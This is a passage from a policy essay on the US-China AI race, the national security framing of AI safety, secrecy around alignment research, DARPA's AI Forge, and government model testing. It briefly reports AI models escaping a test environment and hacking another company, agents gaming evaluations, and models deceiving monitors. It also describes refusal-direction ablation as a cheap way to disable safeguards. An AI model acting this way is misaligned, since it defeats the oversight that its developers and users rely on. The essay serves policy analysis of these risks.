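Katzke and Futerman don't expect governments to hold back for humanity's sake. In one of their examples, the United States believes there is a 10% chance that it will lose control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it doesn't, it believes there is a 20% chance that China will build one and either lose control of it or gain military dominance. A government that cares only about survival would build it. By the same reasoning, that government would hold back if an agreement could cut the 20% risk to below 10%.

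People who say a race is unavoidable often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* sums up their reasoning as "if we don't build it, then they will", where "they" may be another company but is above all China. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out the payoffs this view implies but reject the view itself. Katzke and Futerman think the situation is a trust dilemma, in which the players rank the outcomes differently.

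| What happens | Value to a state in the prisoner's dilemma | Value to a state in the trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| It races and its rival holds back | 4 | 2 |
| Neither races | 3 | 10 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| It holds back and its rival races | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does, so its promises to hold back are worthless. In the trust dilemma, a state does better by racing only if its rival races. Mutual restraint is then stable, because a state that expects its rival to hold back has no reason to race. A race is also stable, because neither state wants to hold back alone.

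With these trust-dilemma payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will. That is why Katzke and Futerman think an agreement could survive with imperfect inspection. But the 11% figure depends on valuing mutual restraint at 10. If it were worth 3, the order of preferences would be the same, but the threshold would rise to 50%. Much of their optimism about cooperation therefore comes from how bad they expect a race to be.

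Inspection also drew the most criticism from readers. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to stand apart from civilian AI, with huge data centers that satellites could see. Several readers thought superintelligence was more likely to arrive in small steps, each a useful commercial product, which would leave inspectors no separate project to look for. A government might also hide a data center in a steel mill, which already draws a lot of power. Katzke and Futerman concede that control would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or use much less computing power.

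Other readers questioned the premises. American officials may want cheap labor and faster growth from AI rather than military domination, which would give rivals less reason to attack. The United States and China may already be racing in ways they can deny, through data centers, chip restrictions and military contracts, and no war has followed. Even if both governments prefer restraint, companies that expect to profit from racing might push them into a prisoner's dilemma.

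These objections limit the argument but don't defeat it. The argument works well against Aschenbrenner, who holds both premises, but less well against an official who only wants American technology to stay ahead. Katzke and Futerman accept that such a policy need not involve a race to superintelligence.

### Does talking about a race start one?

Aschenbrenner calls his essay's prediction of a government project descriptive, but Futerman thinks it helps to create the world it describes. By Futerman's count, the essay mentions "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. It uses "existential" seven times, three times for an "existential race" with China and only once clearly for the danger that AI itself poses to humanity. Futerman relies on Sears's finding that efforts to protect humanity fail when national rivalry prevails, and argues that the essay encourages that rivalry.

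Word counts measure what Aschenbrenner emphasized, but not how the essay affected its readers. Futerman's point about the lead is more persuasive. To build a large lead, the government would have to convince itself that national survival depends on winning, and then abandon that belief just as victory was close in order to use the lead for safety. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging example because it continued after the German bomb program had failed.

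Some safety advocates still find Aschenbrenner's approach more realistic. They think political opposition to ordinary regulation is so strong that security officials may be the only people in Washington who could act. They also point out that Aschenbrenner thinks alignment is solvable, and that an extra six months at the right time could make a great difference. If he is right, a lead of one or two years would be worth far more than a lead of one or two months. If alignment takes decades to solve, neither lead would be long enough, and hurrying would mainly bring the danger sooner.

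Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take on the broader view that racing serves a country's own interests. They identify four assumptions behind it:

- AGI is technically feasible soon.
- Whoever controls AGI, while competitors do not, will be able to dominate everyone else.
- A country's security and prosperity depend on who that is.
- Somebody else is racing or is likely to start.

Even if all four are true, they argue, racing makes several catastrophes more likely. A misaligned system might take over, or the people controlling an aligned one might misuse it. A rival might start a preventive war. Rapid disruptions might pile up until society could no longer recover. People might also gradually lose control by handing more and more decisions to AI systems. These dangers rest on different assumptions, so doubting that AI will take over doesn't rule out the others.

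The fourth assumption matters most for anyone using the security framing to raise money. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum allow that racing may be justified if the other side is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible and that a country's own conduct affects what its rival does. An advocate who tells Congress that China is racing, to win money for alignment, may therefore help cause China to race.

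*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds that companies also use the national security argument to oppose regulation. OpenAI, for instance, has opposed certain rules on the use of copyrighted material, saying they would hurt America's chances against China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says that much of the lobbying about a Chinese threat comes from the technology industry, and compares it with earlier cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated foreign dangers.

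A claim can be true even if a company benefits from it, but the company's interest still creates a problem for safety advocates. They may spend years persuading legislators that AI will decide the fate of nations, and a lobbyist can then agree and add that safety rules would slow America down.

### Reasons to doubt that safety advocates are to blame

The AI race began before the safety campaign turned to national security arguments. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modeled such a race in 2013. The United States had already restricted exports of advanced chips to China by the time Hammond proposed his Manhattan Project in May 2023. Companies were also competing for money and researchers without encouragement from the Pentagon. The U.S.-China commission's call for a race to AGI did not include safety research.

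So safety advocates didn't start the race, but they could still speed it up. How much they do depends on which part of their message officials believe.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and a faster, riskier one. The country that gets AGI first receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, the catastrophic risk reduces both countries' payoffs by c. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates still has a chance, x, of getting there first. Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's chance of winning from one half to 1 − x, which adds (0.5 − x)(A − B) to its expected payoff before c is subtracted. If that gain is more than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If it is less than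 c, they can settle on the slower pace as long as each trusts the other.

Suppose first place is worth 10, second place is worth 2, and the slower country has a 25% chance of winning. A country then gains 2 by accelerating alone. The two countries race if they estimate the shared loss at 1, but restraint becomes possible if they estimate it at 3.

The national security case for safety affects both sides of this comparison. Advocates make the gap between first and second place look larger when they tell officials that AI will be decisive, and they make the danger look greater when they explain that nobody yet knows how to control such a system. Defense officials are used to thinking about the gap, because comparing American strength with that of rivals is part of their job. Loss of control is less familiar and easier to put off, as the commissioner Michael Kuiken showed when Axios asked him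 about it, so an advocate who wants restraint probably has to spend most of the meeting on it.

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that adding existential risks to a game between states could create conditions for cooperation. Roussel and colleagues go further and argue that governments have become more worried since 2023. They cite that year's open letters, the British safety summit at Bletchley Park and the new AI safety institutes. But Britain and the United States have since dropped "safety" from their institutes' names, which suggests that official worry can also fall.

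Fear also has to be mutual, and each side has to be able to check what the other is doing. A country that knows its rival has stopped racing has a reason to stop as well. Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous, but their finding concerns knowing exactly how far ahead a rival is, which shows a country whether cutting corners would win. An inspector who visits a laboratory to confirm that a rival has stopped would probably also learn something about how far ahead it is. Governments have often refused arms control for a similar reason, because inspections that proved compliance would also have exposed military secrets.

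Safety research can be easier to share. Rendall and colleagues note that during the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The United States did not want a Soviet weapon to go off without orders, and it would not want a Chinese company to lose control of a superintelligence, so a defense department could reasonably pay for alignment methods and then give them to its main rival.

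Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang give another reason why a security framing might restrain a race. In *Superintelligence Strategy* they argue that rivals would sabotage any state's attempt to dominate the world through AI, using anything from cyberattacks to strikes on data centers, and that this prospect can deter states from trying. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. In their argument, the threat of the attack that Katzke and Futerman fear is a source of stability.

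Deterrence requires governments to treat AI as a security matter, since they have to watch each other's projects and be ready to act. But Rendall and colleagues doubt that deterrence would be reliable. Cyberattacks might not stop a project, and they find it hard to imagine China or the United States bombing a nuclear-armed rival over research that looked harmless. Either might take the risk if it saw the other's AI improving itself rapidly, but then deterrence would work only in an extreme crisis. AI progress is also much harder to measure than a missile arsenal, so a government could attack too early or notice too late.

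Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also warn that officials in a race might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control if the alternative were falling behind. The 20% risk in the first example from *Racing to the Precipice* is within that range.

A security strategy doesn't have to rely on either racing or sabotage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), another RAND proposal, would have the United States concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster however fast AI develops, rather than on winning the race or slowing it down. The country would make the AI ecosystem more resilient and prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. This plan would be much less exciting to Congress than a Manhattan Project.

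### Washington and Beijing in 2026

American leaders talk as if they were in a race. The Trump administration titled its 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race*, and in September 2026 President Trump said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" According to Rendall and colleagues, the administration has cited the risk of losing ground to competitors as a reason not to regulate AI.

The United States has been less consistent in its trade policy. It has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, for example by allowing Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that truly believed national survival depended on getting to superintelligence first would be unlikely to sell its rival the hardware. Officials seem to have applied the race argument more strictly to safety rules at home than to profitable sales abroad. That fits the complaint about companies and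 security language better than the idea of a race between two frightened states.

China's behavior is harder to interpret. Rendall and colleagues see no clear public sign that it is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". However, Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, has announced a plan to develop superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment. Like the leading American developers, Alibaba is a company, not a government. Nobody outside the two governments can rule out a secret program.

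None of this shows whether American safety advocates have made China move faster. To find out, a researcher would need to trace a Chinese decision back to an American security program and separate the program's effect from those of chip controls, company announcements and ordinary ambition. The critics of racing haven't done that. They are also a fairly small group. Leonard Dung is an author of *Against racing to AGI*, of the *Triple Risk* article and of the moratorium model by Roussel and colleagues, so agreement among these three works counts for less than agreement among three independent ones would.

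A program's size and type probably matter more than the words advocates use to sell it. DARPA's AI Forge began as a line in the *Winning the Race* plan, so the White House was willing to fund interpretability and control research while calling for victory. Beijing seems unlikely to speed up its AI development because an American university received up to $1.5 million to study how a neural network works. Hammond's government data centers, which would train models more powerful than any company could afford, could more plausibly have that effect. Chinese intelligence would have great difficulty telling them apart from the start of the project the commission wanted.

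## What does secrecy do to safety research?

Chinese intelligence would find it easier to tell an American safety laboratory from one racing to build AGI if the safety laboratory published its results. But the government often limits who may take part in defense research and who may read about it. Under the same limits, alignment researchers would have fewer colleagues to catch their mistakes, and fewer developers could use what they found. The limits have a purpose, because some of the material safety researchers handle would be dangerous in the wrong hands.

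Classification is the strictest limit on sharing research. Officials mark information confidential, secret or top secret according to the damage its release could do, and only people with a matching security clearance and a need to know may see it. Clearances usually take months and go almost entirely to US citizens. A looser category, controlled unclassified information (CUI), covers other material that agencies must protect, such as technical data about military equipment. An agency can also write restrictions into a research contract, for example by requiring its approval before researchers publish. Whoever owns a method can also refuse to let other AI developers use it. Universities normally own the inventions they make with federal money, while the government gets a license to use them.

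Export controls apply to knowledge as well as goods. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using two of the company's models. Five Democratic senators described the episode in an August 2026 letter. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it disabled both models worldwide, which also cut off anyone using them for safety research. The department cited an undisclosed security concern, which later accounts described as a narrow jailbreak, meaning a way around a model's safeguards. It lifted the controls after eighteen days of private negotiation.

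### NSDD-189

The main protection for university research against such restrictions is National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan issued in September 1985. Officials in his administration had worried that the Soviet Union was getting military technology from American laboratories. A National Academies panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell, investigated in 1982 and found that universities accounted for very little of the leakage. The panel thought the country would be safer staying ahead through open research than trying to hide what it knew.

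The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. It excludes proprietary research and industrial development, design and production. The policy is that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted." If national security requires control, the government is supposed to classify the research, and agencies should decide whether to do so before they award the money. They may not restrict unclassified fundamental research unless a statute provides for it.

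NSDD-189 still holds. Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, reaffirmed it in November 2001, during the anthrax attacks. In 2010 Ashton Carter, then the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, told the department how to apply it. Basic research (6.1) counts as fundamental research whether a university or a company does it. Applied research (6.2) counts if it takes place on a university campus, with rare exceptions for work likely to reveal critical features of military systems. So researchers could normally publish a 6.1 study of why networks acquire unintended goals. They could normally publish a 6.2 method for detecting such goals if they developed it on a university campus, but perhaps not if they developed it at a company. A 6.3 monitor for a prototype weapon would have no protection.

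NSDD-189's protection has some gaps. A president could replace the directive without asking Congress, and the funding agency has a large say in which projects count as fundamental research. The directive's exception for statutes allows export controls, although export rules have an exemption for fundamental research that scientists intend to publish. The directive also protects findings better than it protects researchers, since DARPA reviews the key people on every fundamental research proposal for undue foreign influence, under Pentagon rules updated in May 2025.

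### Who owns and publishes the DARPA work?

AI Forge, DARPA's program for university research on interpretability, control and robustness, is fairly open about results. *AI Forge Program* (2026), DARPA's notice inviting universities to describe their capabilities, told any university unwilling to share its intellectual property not to respond. The later rules, which GovSignals published, call for permissive open-source licenses. DARPA prefers Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software, and a team needs government approval to use an equivalent license. A Chinese company could presumably use the published code as freely as an American one, which is good if the code makes AI easier to control.

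It is less clear who may publish papers. All proposed work must qualify as fundamental research, which under NSDD-189 normally means the researchers are free to publish, but none of the published rules explicitly guarantees this. In its notice, DARPA also asked universities whether they could support classified research and work involving controlled unclassified information, and which contract terms, such as publication restrictions, tended to slow them down. These may be routine questions, or DARPA may want to keep its options open for later projects. The subcontract that each winning university signs should settle whether its researchers can publish.

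Foreign researchers can take part, but only in some roles. The notice included an expected requirement that all key research personnel be citizens or permanent residents. The later rules apply that requirement only to the principal investigator and co-investigators, so someone on an H-1B work visa may serve as a technical lead. Every foreign participant, including permanent residents, must submit a written justification, a government form and two identity documents, and get DARPA's approval before joining the pitch. That is a lot of paperwork for a twelve-month project in a field that recruits worldwide. The rules describe no route for researchers based abroad.

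AICRAFT, the pilot that lends engineers to alignment researchers, has vaguer terms. AE Studio did not specify in its call for applicants who would own the code and data or who could publish. One reader asked about both but seems to have received no public answer. The call listed no citizenship requirement, though participants had to be able to sign a subcontract with the company. AE Studio described the work as 6.1 research, so under Carter's guidance it should count as fundamental even though a company is doing it.

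The first money to reach alignment researchers through DARPA has therefore come with few formal limits on sharing. That could change as the research gets closer to use. One of DARPA's published AI Forge challenges concerns an AI agent that works with data at several classification levels and must not leak any from one level to another. A university team could study this with made-up secrets and publish what it learned. The military would eventually want to test the system with real secrets, and it would probably classify any failures.

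### Compartments in the Manhattan Project

The secrecy around a government AI project would be much stricter. The Manhattan Project, which many proposals take as their model, shows some of the likely effects. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, compartmentalized the work so that people were told only what they needed for their own jobs. Most of the roughly 130,000 people employed at its peak found out what they had been making when they heard about Hiroshima.

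This caused a safety problem at Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that enriched uranium, according to Richard Feynman, then a young physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, who told the story years later. The Army knew roughly how much enriched uranium a bomb needed and assumed that smaller amounts were safe to store. But water slows neutrons, so a much smaller amount of uranium can start a chain reaction when it is dissolved in water. The physicist Emilio Segrè visited the plant, saw workers moving tanks of uranium solution and realized that nobody there knew this. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, sent Feynman to explain the danger and told him to say that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff were informed. Feynman insisted that the staff couldn't follow safety rules reliably without understanding the reasons for them.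 Once they knew the physics, they could redesign the plant themselves.

An AI project could easily repeat the mistake. A team that monitors one model needs to know how an earlier model deceived its monitors, but a strict security officer might decide that the team doesn't need that information.

Los Alamos was more open internally. Oppenheimer held a weekly colloquium where cleared scientists discussed the whole problem, although Groves disliked it. In the summer of 1944, measurements showed that plutonium from reactors would not work in the simplest bomb design, and the laboratory reorganized within weeks around a harder one. It probably helped that so many of the staff already understood the alternatives. A secret project can therefore keep some of the benefits of open science, but only among people with clearance.

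Secrecy also made it harder to object to the bomb's use. In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard and about 70 colleagues in Chicago signed a petition asking President Truman not to use atomic bombs on Japan unless it had refused to surrender after learning the detailed terms. Oppenheimer discouraged its circulation at Los Alamos. The petition reached the War Department on August 1, five days before Hiroshima, and Truman apparently never saw it. When Szilard tried to publish it after the war, the Army classified it. Another physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left Los Alamos in late 1944 because Germany no longer seemed to be building a bomb, but he had agreed not to tell his colleagues why.

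More openness might not have changed the decision. Oppenheimer and three other senior physicists, who knew far more about the weapon than those who signed Szilard's petition, advised in June 1945 that they saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. But the objectors never had a chance to take their case to Congress or the public, or even to most of the other people working on the bomb.

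Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a centralized AGI project have a dissent channel that must resolve complaints, not merely record them, and that lets a surrogate argue the case so the dissenter stays anonymous. She also suggests protecting whistleblowers who reasonably believe that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely, whereas current law requires a "substantial and specific danger". Szilard had no such safeguards. They might have got his petition to Truman sooner, though they would not have made the other scientists aware of it.

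The Manhattan Project's secrecy did not stop Soviet espionage, and Stalin knew about the project before Truman did. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, both physicists at Los Alamos, separately gave the Soviet Union descriptions of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy of it. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet program a year or two.

Groves might have answered that Fuchs worked at the one site where scientists could talk fairly freely, and that stricter limits on what they could tell each other would have given him less to steal. That is probably true, but the same limits might have delayed the switch to the new design.

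### What is worth hiding?

The argument for secrecy is strongest for model weights. A company can train its model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor how people use it, and ban users. A thief who has the weights can run the model without that oversight and retrain it to stop refusing or to pursue different goals, so alignment offers no protection either. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing their weights. Security agencies have useful experience with this kind of threat that AI companies and philanthropists lack.

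Some research findings also help attackers. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models and found that each one's refusals depended on a single direction in its internal activity. Removing that direction largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests. This was interpretability research, which safety funders want more of, but it also showed attackers a cheap way to disable a safeguard. A detailed report on how a model helped someone plan a biological attack could be even more dangerous.

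However, Arditi's technique requires access to a model's internals, so an attacker with only chat access can't use it. If companies keep their weights secure, researchers can publish more about how the models work with less risk.

Alignment methods gain the most from openness. If a method is secret, only developers who know it can use it, and loss of control over an AI system abroad could still harm Americans. Outsiders also need to see a method to find its flaws, and wrongly believing that a method works may be worse than having none.

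Developers can also learn from each other's failures. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic later confirmed its own models had done the same thing three times. Whether or not the first disclosure prompted the second, the two gave every other developer a reason to check its own tests. If a classified laboratory had discovered the problem, companies without clearances might not have heard about it until their own models did the same.

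Developers should usually keep the exact test questions private, because a model may train on any that are published. DARPA points out that capable agents can also game an evaluation once they learn that they are in one. But developers can still publish the score, what the test measured and how the model failed. If the test finds a dangerous capability, they can announce that the model crossed a threshold without describing the steps. When a flaw can be fixed, security researchers have long told the company privately and published after a set period, often 90 days. That works for many jailbreaks, but less well for a weakness that nobody knows how to repair.

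### What METR saw

Anthropic has claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, examined the claim in October 2026 in its *Review of the ‘Misalignment in high-stakes settings’ section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough rather than because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. METR also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

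METR saw examples that Anthropic left out of the public report, and concluded from them that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold them, since examples of what a monitor misses could help someone evade it. But a reader with only the public report would have trusted the monitoring too much.

This is a single case, and the secrets belonged to a company, not the government. But it suggests that when some material has to stay private, letting an independent reviewer see all of it and publish a verdict can limit the damage. The public still has to trust the reviewer. In a classified program, the reviewer would also need a clearance, which the government could refuse or revoke, and officials could demand to approve the verdict before publication.

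### An unpublished agreement

Since the summer of 2026, the White House has been reviewing the most powerful AI models under unpublished terms. On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to set up a classified process for testing the models, according to *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, a summary by the law firm McDermott.

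Officials and companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia met in Washington on August 4 to review a draft safety framework. According to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026), the framework would reportedly cover only models with the most advanced hacking abilities. Companies would give the government access to a model up to 30 days before its release, and Forlini reported that only participating companies would know the details. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to regulating such an important technology with rules that were both secret and voluntary.

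*As AI models break free, White House works with firms on secret safety measures* (Tucker, 2026) reported both the talks and five senators' criticism, made the day before, of an "ad-hoc" strategy. The senators, who included the defense appropriator Chris Coons, accepted that some interventions might be justified. But they complained that nobody could predict them, and that customers who feared losing access to American models would turn to Chinese ones. They noted that one blacklisted Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after the June order against Anthropic. They asked the administration to name its standards, its legal authority and the officials in charge, to explain how a company could appeal, and to say whether independent experts could help with the testing. They wanted the answers within 30 days in an unclassified letter, with a classified annex if necessary.

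That request is a reasonable model for deciding what to publish and what to keep secret. It didn't ask for exploits or test questions, and a foreign spy would gain little from knowing how a company can appeal. Without the standards, as Aya Ibrahim put it in the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, the public "can’t scrutinize the quality or the relevance of the benchmarks".

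A Semafor columnist was less worried. He agreed that secret tests for drugs or cars would inspire no confidence, but thought the government didn't yet have much to hide, because nobody knows how to certify a model as safe. He thought the reviews were really meant to give the government an early look at new hacking capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. If he is right, the secrecy is easier to defend, but the reviews shouldn't be mistaken for a safety check. The need to keep hacking capabilities private is also a poor reason for hiding the procedure along with the findings.

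CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the White House had finalized its testing framework in August. On September 9, more than two dozen organizations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked President Trump to release it. He had not done so by mid-October. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* that it was unclear, among other things, whether companies could still share models with foreign governments.

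According to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), which summarizes another outlet's report, the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared them with partners. A delay of a few weeks would be much milder than Britain's loss of access to atomic secrets in 1946. But British testers work on many of the same dangers as their American counterparts, and while they wait, nobody outside the United States is checking the American results.

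The administration has made some of its arrangements public. On September 30 six companies signed a joint commitment with the White House that includes independent audits, which Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes as part of a self-regulatory approach. If the auditors can see what METR saw and publish their conclusions, the audits could make up for some of the secrecy elsewhere.

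Outside researchers can no longer read the results of CAISI, the government's own testing body. A U.S. Senate letter of June 2026, posted on Senator Ted Budd's website, praised the center for publicly comparing Chinese models with American ones. That same month, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, officials told it to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration carried out the executive order. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) says that by November the center had stopped publishing its research, had no permanent leader, and had its staff reporting to the White House. The plan for CAISI+ would have given the center a direct line to the President, a much larger budget and a duty to report to Congress each year. So far its staff report to the White House, but it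 has not received the larger budget.

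## Do military priorities change which risks get studied?

CAISI has had three names in about three years. It began in late 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. By October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Its British counterpart, the AI Safety Institute, became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. None of the newer names includes the word "safety". Some safety advocates fear that research on accidents and loss of control will disappear too, because security institutions are used to looking for an enemy and may overlook dangers that don't involve one.

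### The renamed institutes

The British institute opened in November 2023 to test four subjects: dual-use capabilities, effects on society, the safety and security of the systems themselves, and loss of control. Its remit narrowed when it was renamed. According to the Center for AI Policy's summary, the institute would concentrate on harms with a clear perpetrator, namely biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Bias and freedom of speech were explicitly out of scope.

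The group objected to neglecting malfunctions but didn't much mind the name. It thought some people had come to associate "AI safety" with emotional harm, a highly partisan subject. It said American policymakers could copy the name change as long as their own institute kept studying the technical risks in AI systems.

That is roughly what happened in Britain. Five months after the renaming, the institute launched the Alignment Project, which funds research on a danger that can arise without a human perpetrator. The new remit left out bias, but it didn't stop the government from paying for alignment research. The new name may even have helped, if the word "security" made ministers more willing to fund the institute, but there is no direct evidence of that.

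The American institute moved toward industry as well as security. Under President Biden it studied the risks in AI systems and offered guidance on reducing them. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that it would focus more on the potential of commercial AI, while still evaluating systems for safety and vulnerabilities. According to SSTI, a nonprofit that follows science policy, the Commerce Department's announcement gave the renamed institute tasks such as serving as industry's main government contact for testing and helping companies develop voluntary standards. The department also told it to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks, such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, but loss of control over a highly capable system is hard to demonstrate before it happens.

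The center's publications were broader than those examples suggest. By mid-2026, NIST listed guidance on the statistics of testing language models, a review of how organizations monitor AI systems after release, and an initiative on AI agents. Researchers need sound statistics to measure how often a model deceives people, just as they do to measure its knowledge of pathogens. But none of these is specifically about misaligned goals, and the center has since stopped publishing its research. In late May NIST also renamed its consortium of outside organizations working on AI safety. The National (2026) quoted the agency as saying that the group would "continue some of its previous work", which does not specify what it would drop.

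The center's new managers may affect what it studies more than its name does. Reuters, citing another outlet, said that three senior officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. With Cairncross partly in charge, the center is likely to prioritize the risk of hacking. A center named for superintelligence ought to study whether anyone could control one, but the name doesn't guarantee that it will.

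Congress may change the name again. A House Science Committee bill (2026) would establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" at NIST. The committee advanced the bill in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

### What DARPA wants from AI Forge

AI Forge is a better test of whether military money narrows research, because DARPA has published in detail what it wants studied. Five of the program's 15 challenges, those on adversarial robustness, concern a deliberate attacker, while the other ten would matter even if the United States had no enemies.

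Some of the ten resemble the work of an alignment laboratory. DARPA writes that many AI failures are "failures of intent" rather than ordinary software bugs, and describes two kinds. In goal misspecification, the training objective doesn't capture what people wanted, so a system rewarded for closing repair requests might close them without repairing anything. In goal misgeneralization, a system does well in training but fails badly in a new situation. For example, a delivery robot could learn to drive north because the depot was always to the north in training, and then drive the wrong way when the depot is to the south.

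DARPA wants models that recognize the limits of their competence and ask a person for guidance when the stakes are high. One challenge assumes that an AI agent may not be trustworthy, since its learned goals may differ from its operator's, and mentions the possibility of an automated scientist going rogue. Another concerns how people can judge scientific work by systems that know more than any human expert. DARPA also wants tests for deception, goals that drift over time, and rare but catastrophic failures. Its long-term aim is to preserve meaningful human control over systems more capable than today's.

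This agenda covers much more than misuse, and it includes more on alignment than the Commerce Department's announcement did. The military's priorities appear mainly in the conditions that DARPA attaches. The agency wants researchers to guarantee containment "without degrading mission effectiveness" and to correct a misbehaving agent "without degrading mission performance". Defenses against an attacker should also preserve mission performance. If an enemy takes over some of the agents in a group, the rest should still be able to achieve the group's main objectives.

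Commercial developers also want safeguards that don't make a product slow or unhelpful, because customers tend to switch those off. DARPA accepts some trade-offs, and it wants operators to be able to pause an agent. The difficulty comes with dangers that no safeguard can prevent without greatly reducing performance. A researcher who found that nobody should deploy a certain type of agent would have learned something important about safety, but would not have met DARPA's challenge.

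Continual learning lets a system keep learning from new data while it is in use. The system can adapt quickly to a changing battlefield, but it also gradually becomes different from the one that passed its tests. DARPA "takes the position that the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks" and asks researchers to make it secure. AI Forge is therefore unlikely to fund work arguing that the risks outweigh the benefits.

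The agenda also leaves out the risk that an operator intends something harmful, which none of its 15 challenges concerns. Its standard for judging a system is largely whether the system does what its operator intends.

### Speed and "imperfect alignment"

DARPA funds research, but other parts of the Pentagon decide which AI systems to buy and how soon to use them. They work under an AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on January 9 as a memo from Secretary Pete Hegseth. Under the heading "Speed Wins", Hegseth told his senior leaders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

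The sentence is often read as a judgment about AI alignment, and it probably is one, but the memo never defines "alignment". Elsewhere it uses "align" in the bureaucratic sense, as when it orders officials to make sure existing policy aligns with its directives, so Hegseth could have meant that offices shouldn't wait until they all agree. The Navy's AI strategy repeats the trade-off, and the technology news site The Decoder, in its account of that strategy, takes the line to be about AI systems.

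The rest of the memo has the same emphasis. Hegseth wants the military to be using the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying them. He lists testing, evaluation and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate where they slow down experiments and deployment. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. He calls for measurements of deployment speed, usage and effect on missions, but not for a count of accidents. One of the memo's priority projects would use AI agents in battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike.

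There is a reasonable argument for hurrying. Approval processes designed for older software can take so long that a model is out of date before anyone is allowed to use it, and soldiers may die for lack of a tool that works. Adoption has been fast. The Decoder reports that GenAI.mil, the department's main generative AI platform, went from 80,000 daily users in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026. But 30 days leaves little time to examine a new model with whatever methods AI Forge produces. Even if DARPA pays for an excellent test for hidden goals, the officials who buy AI might never have to use it.

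Congress has shown some interest in the longer term. In the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, it told the department to set up a steering committee on more advanced AI, including AGI, and to consider the technology's risks as well as its uses. But the fiscal 2027 spending bills suggest a different priority. Even the House committee's proposed funding for DAWG, the drone office, is many times what AI Forge seems likely to award in a year.

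### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Hegseth's memo also ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. Anthropic was already resisting that demand.

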